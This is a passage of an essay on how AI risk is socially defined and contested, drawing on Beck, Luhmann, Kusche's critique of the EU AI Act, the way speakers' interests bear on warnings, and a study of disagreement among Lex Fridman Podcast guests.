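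Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of September, an FTC official confirmed a wider inquiry into AI companies. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Investigators with legal powers can request records that METR could see only if they were offered, but they have to know which records to request.

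Employees can tell outsiders about the risks they see. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a public letter that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it covers illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism, and to let staff warn the public if no adequate confidential channel existed. Some of this has since become law. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. These laws give stronger protection than the provision that the drafters removed from the EU's AI Code of Practice.

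On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council heard testimony from witnesses from AI companies and people who had recently left them. California's act might not have protected such testimony. It applies to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and covers reports to managers, the state's attorney general or a federal authority.

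## Whether a definition of risk can be wrong

Someone who warns a city council about an AI system assumes that the danger exists whether or not any law lists it. Beck's concept seems to undermine that assumption. If a risk exists only because people with authority have defined it, no definition can be mistaken, and British ministers were not wrong to call beef safe in 1990. If a risk exists whatever anyone says, the ministers were wrong, and the power to define risks looks like only the power to make mistakes about them. Critics have complained since the 1990s that Beck tried to hold both views.

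### Beck's two answers

In his Seoul lecture, Beck says relations of definition should be understood "in a constructivist sense" and that risks exist by "becoming real" rather than by being real. He also warns there that modernity faces its "own destructive potential" and that compensation will come too late if climate change cannot be reversed. Elsewhere he writes that nuclear, chemical, genetic and ecological hazards could cause annihilation.

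Beck knew about the tension between realism and constructionism. *Living Dangerously* (Mythen 2001), a doctoral thesis on the risk society, quotes him as saying that the choice between them is pragmatic, "a matter of choosing the appropriate means for a desired goal". Beck thought that strict realists overlook the values in their own methods, and that strict relativists lose sight of how dangerous things are. Mythen illustrates the problem with relativism by comparing dropping a glass on one's foot with dropping a nuclear bomb, which are both risky but not equally dangerous.

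Mythen objects that Beck is mostly a realist, who accepts scientific reports of global warming almost without reservation and treats cultural interpretation as coming after experts have found the hazard. Beck therefore makes the same separation between objective risk and subjective perception that he criticizes expert bodies for making. Mythen also cites the sociologist Peter Dickens, who thought Beck was confused because he treated all knowledge as a social construction while attributing the disasters he feared to real mechanisms.

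Rasborg (2012), in *'(World) risk society' or 'new rationalities of risk'?*, finds the same ambiguity in Beck's accounts of knowledge and of the mass media. He suggests that "risk society" might better describe a change in how people in late modern societies understand themselves than a new reality produced by technology. That would remove the inconsistency but give up much of what Beck wanted to say, and it would not explain physical contamination such as the caesium in Cumbrian lambs.

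The best defence of Beck is that the danger is real but its recognition is social. People in Britain were eating infected beef in 1989, when the official definition of the risk left them out. The definition was wrong, but it still influenced what vets could disclose and how long shoppers went on buying beef. Ministers had the power to make a mistake that harmed other people, and the mistake probably made the danger worse, since people eat more of a food they believe is safe.

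This defence needs a way to say that a danger is real, but every way of measuring danger has a social history. Krohn and Krücken, in *Risiko als Konstruktion und Wirklichkeit* ("Risk as Construction and Reality"), handle this problem better than Beck did. They set his 1988 book against the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who explained growing alarm about technology largely by the growth of the environmental movement. Krohn and Krücken object that nobody can compare two perceptions of a risk without a measure that is fairly independent of both. Without a distinction between perceived and actual risk, people could not argue about whether a fear was justified.

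But the usual measure, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, also has a history. Krohn and Krücken trace it to long-distance trade. Sale contracts from the twelfth century stated in Latin who bore the risk while goods were in transit, and insurance policies followed in the fourteenth. It took insurers much longer to sort dangers into classes and count enough losses to set reliable premiums. Krohn and Krücken conclude that risks are as objective as they are socially constructed. The two are compatible, just as a sheep has a definite weight even though people invented the kilogram.

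A definition of risk usually combines factual claims with a choice, and it can go wrong in either part. California's figure of 50 deaths is a choice, so no fact could refute it, though a critic might show that it defeats the legislators' purpose. The hospital that measured need by cost defeated its own purpose in this way. The European drafters demoted discrimination partly on the claim that it is not specific to the most capable models, which research could disprove. Forecasts of extinction are also factual claims, but we may never have the evidence to correct them.

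### Luhmann on risk and danger

Luhmann, Beck's opponent in the 1980s, avoided the question of whether risks are real by asking whose decision people blame for a possible harm. For him, people face a risk when they attribute the harm to their own decision, and a danger when they attribute it to someone else's. (Beck used "danger" for harm from nature.) A driver who overtakes on a bend takes a risk and puts the oncoming driver in danger, though both would be in the same crash. He also refused to treat safety as the opposite of risk, because nobody can be completely safe.

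The sociologist Isabel Kusche applied these ideas to the EU's AI Act in 2024, when legislators had agreed on the text but it was not yet in force. On this view, testing cannot remove the difference between those who decide and those who are affected. If the firm that sells the imaginary hiring tool cut its rate of wrongful rejections from 10% to 1%, applicants would be much better off, but each would still depend on a decision she had no part in. Kusche similarly argues that employees evaluated by an AI system have the same options whether or not they trust it, and that they may not even notice the harm.

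Trust complicates Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger, because people who choose to trust a system become partly responsible for the result. A company that persuades customers to trust a chatbot therefore turns some of their danger into risk without making the chatbot any safer.

Kusche mainly criticises the AI Act for presenting political judgements as assessments of risk. Regulators of nuclear power at least tried to estimate the chance of an accident before politicians decided whether to accept it, though in practice the two steps often overlapped. The Act covers harms to fundamental rights, and courts have always allowed proportionate limits on rights, so someone must weigh a right against other aims before they can say that a system harms it.

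Kusche finds every item on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses plausible, but she finds no rule from which anyone could derive the list. The Commission may add a use if its risk is at least equivalent to that of the uses already listed, but the Act gives no method for deciding what is equivalent. Whether a system poses a risk to values therefore depends on how somebody ranks those values, and she expects standards bodies to do much of the ranking where few people will see it. She also points out that the Act is meant to make AI trustworthy by protecting rights, yet it provides for systems that comply with every rule and still put rights at risk.

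She is right that a list like this needs political judgement, but evidence still matters once a use is on the list. Obermeyer's team could count the chronic illnesses that a biased score had hidden and show that a different prediction target would hide fewer. Luhmann's distinction explains why a vendor and an applicant who agree on an error rate still disagree about how to judge it, but it does not help a regulator check whether the vendor has reported the rate correctly.

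The distinction also weakens a common reassurance about extinction, that developers would not build something that could kill them too. The chief executive of an AI company and a farmer in Kenya might face the same probability of death from the same system, but only the chief executive chose to take that risk and stands to become rich if it goes well.

### Claims that serve the people who make them

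Treating definitions of risk as weapons in a struggle can lead us to judge them by who benefits. Galanos's talk *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, on how AI came to be seen as a threat to human survival, describes rival groups competing to make their accounts credible. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had little or no experience of programming AI, spread doomsday scenarios and influenced policy between 2014 and 2018. Researchers in the older tradition of rule-based AI, who remembered how funding had collapsed after earlier hype, often criticised these scenarios.

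Dong Ting's essay *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, extends the argument to governments. She asks why a threat to everyone's survival has not united the world, and answers that defining AI risk has become a form of international competition. In her account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe's emphasis on trustworthy AI extends its expertise in regulation. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Companies and professions also promote the dangers they are best equipped to study. She thinks people now construct the story of a risk first and then look for the technical threat.

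Her account of the United States fits its companies better than its government, which had dropped "safety" from the name of its institute three months earlier. Her argument also applies to her own essay, which first appeared in *China Daily*, a state newspaper, and describes China's position more generously than the other two. She writes that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", and she wants technical research and safeguards to continue however people define the risks.

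A speaker's interest can explain why they make a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Whether AI could cause human extinction depends on what AI systems can do and how people control them, and neither changes with the speaker's motives. Some people also profit from each side. One developer may gain from warnings that make its product look powerful or lead to rules its smaller rivals cannot afford, while another may gain from denials that keep regulators away. If a speaker's interest made a claim false, then "AI could cause extinction" and "AI could not cause extinction" would both be false, which is impossible.

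A speaker's interests affect how much a listener should learn from what the speaker says. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then hears a warning. How much she should change her estimate depends on how likely the speaker was to give the warning if the model was dangerous, and how likely if it was not.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the model is dangerous | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's estimate afterwards |
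|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Company that gains from the warning | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Someone who would warn whatever the facts | 100% | 100% | 10% |

The last warning is worthless as evidence, but the listener should return to the earlier estimate of 10%, not drop to zero. The same calculation applies to a denial from a company that would deny a danger whatever its tests showed.

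Discounting a claim makes sense when listeners have to take the speaker's word for it, or when the speaker chooses which evidence they see. It makes much less sense when they can examine the argument themselves, as readers of the 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion can.

People usually give more weight to testimony when the speaker gives something up to offer it, as when Hinton left Google over his concerns. It can be hard to judge how much a speaker has given up. If Anthropic did report before its stock-market debut that it had crossed its threshold for accelerated AI research, one investor could have read that as an admission of danger and another as an advertisement. Sincere warnings can also be hard to weigh, because a believer in the ideologies that Gebru and Torres describe may warn for reasons that have little to do with the latest evidence.

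Beck saw that institutions can benefit from a danger. *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011) reports a conversation in which he spoke of risks that a self-interested security state amplifies. The historian Lawrence Culver answered that governments had staged danger long before the attacks of September 2001, using "duck and cover" drills and public displays of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Although those governments had plenty of reasons to dramatise the threat, their missiles could have destroyed civilisation.

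### What podcast guests disagree about

If people disagree about AI risk mostly because they hold different values, more evidence will do little to help them agree. In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find out how much of the disagreement comes from values. They studied 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, executives and writers, released between 2018 and March 2026.

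The researchers used language models to summarise what each guest said about AI's effects and to break the reasoning into steps. Two models worked separately and a third made the final decision. Each step was a claim about past or present facts, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The models also filled in unstated steps, assuming that the guest's reasoning was coherent. The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one on the same topic and looked for where the two lines of reasoning contradicted each other.

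The table shows which kinds of claim lay at the root of these contradictions. The figures in brackets give each kind's share of all the claims in the arguments. Where the first figure is higher than the one in brackets, people disagreed about that kind of claim more than its frequency would suggest. Definitions make up the small remainder.

| | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
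| Cause and effect | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

(The 33.4% for values counts every contradiction, not just those at the root.)

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. One of them must be closer to the truth. The dispute over companion chatbots depends more on values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, said that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest her measurements, but he doubted that an artificial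 partner could provide what people value in a relationship. Measuring loneliness further would not settle that disagreement. The study found a larger role for values on this subject, but it covered too few conclusions for that result to be statistically significant.

Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues had reached a similar result about AI risk using a different method, in which experts with opposing views took part in months of structured discussion. The experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, yet they hardly converged. A factual dispute can last for years if the facts that would settle it are still in the future.

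The study has weaknesses. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted lines of reasoning without reservation, but they worked from the models' summaries rather than the original conversations, and they did not check how disagreements were sorted into types. Guests left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to guess most in this category. Koçak and colleagues reply that unstated values had ample opportunity to emerge during the months of discussion, and were not the main cause of disagreement there either.

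A conclusion that sounds factual can also depend on values. When LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks are manageable, he assumes that some level of remaining risk is acceptable. Philosophers of inductive risk find this kind of judgement throughout science.

For Beck's purposes, the study's most serious limit is that it compared guests only on the same topic. Emily Bender and the Future of Life Institute might agree on every forecast about superintelligence and still disagree about whether it deserves more attention than discrimination or the exploitation of workers. The study could not detect that disagreement.
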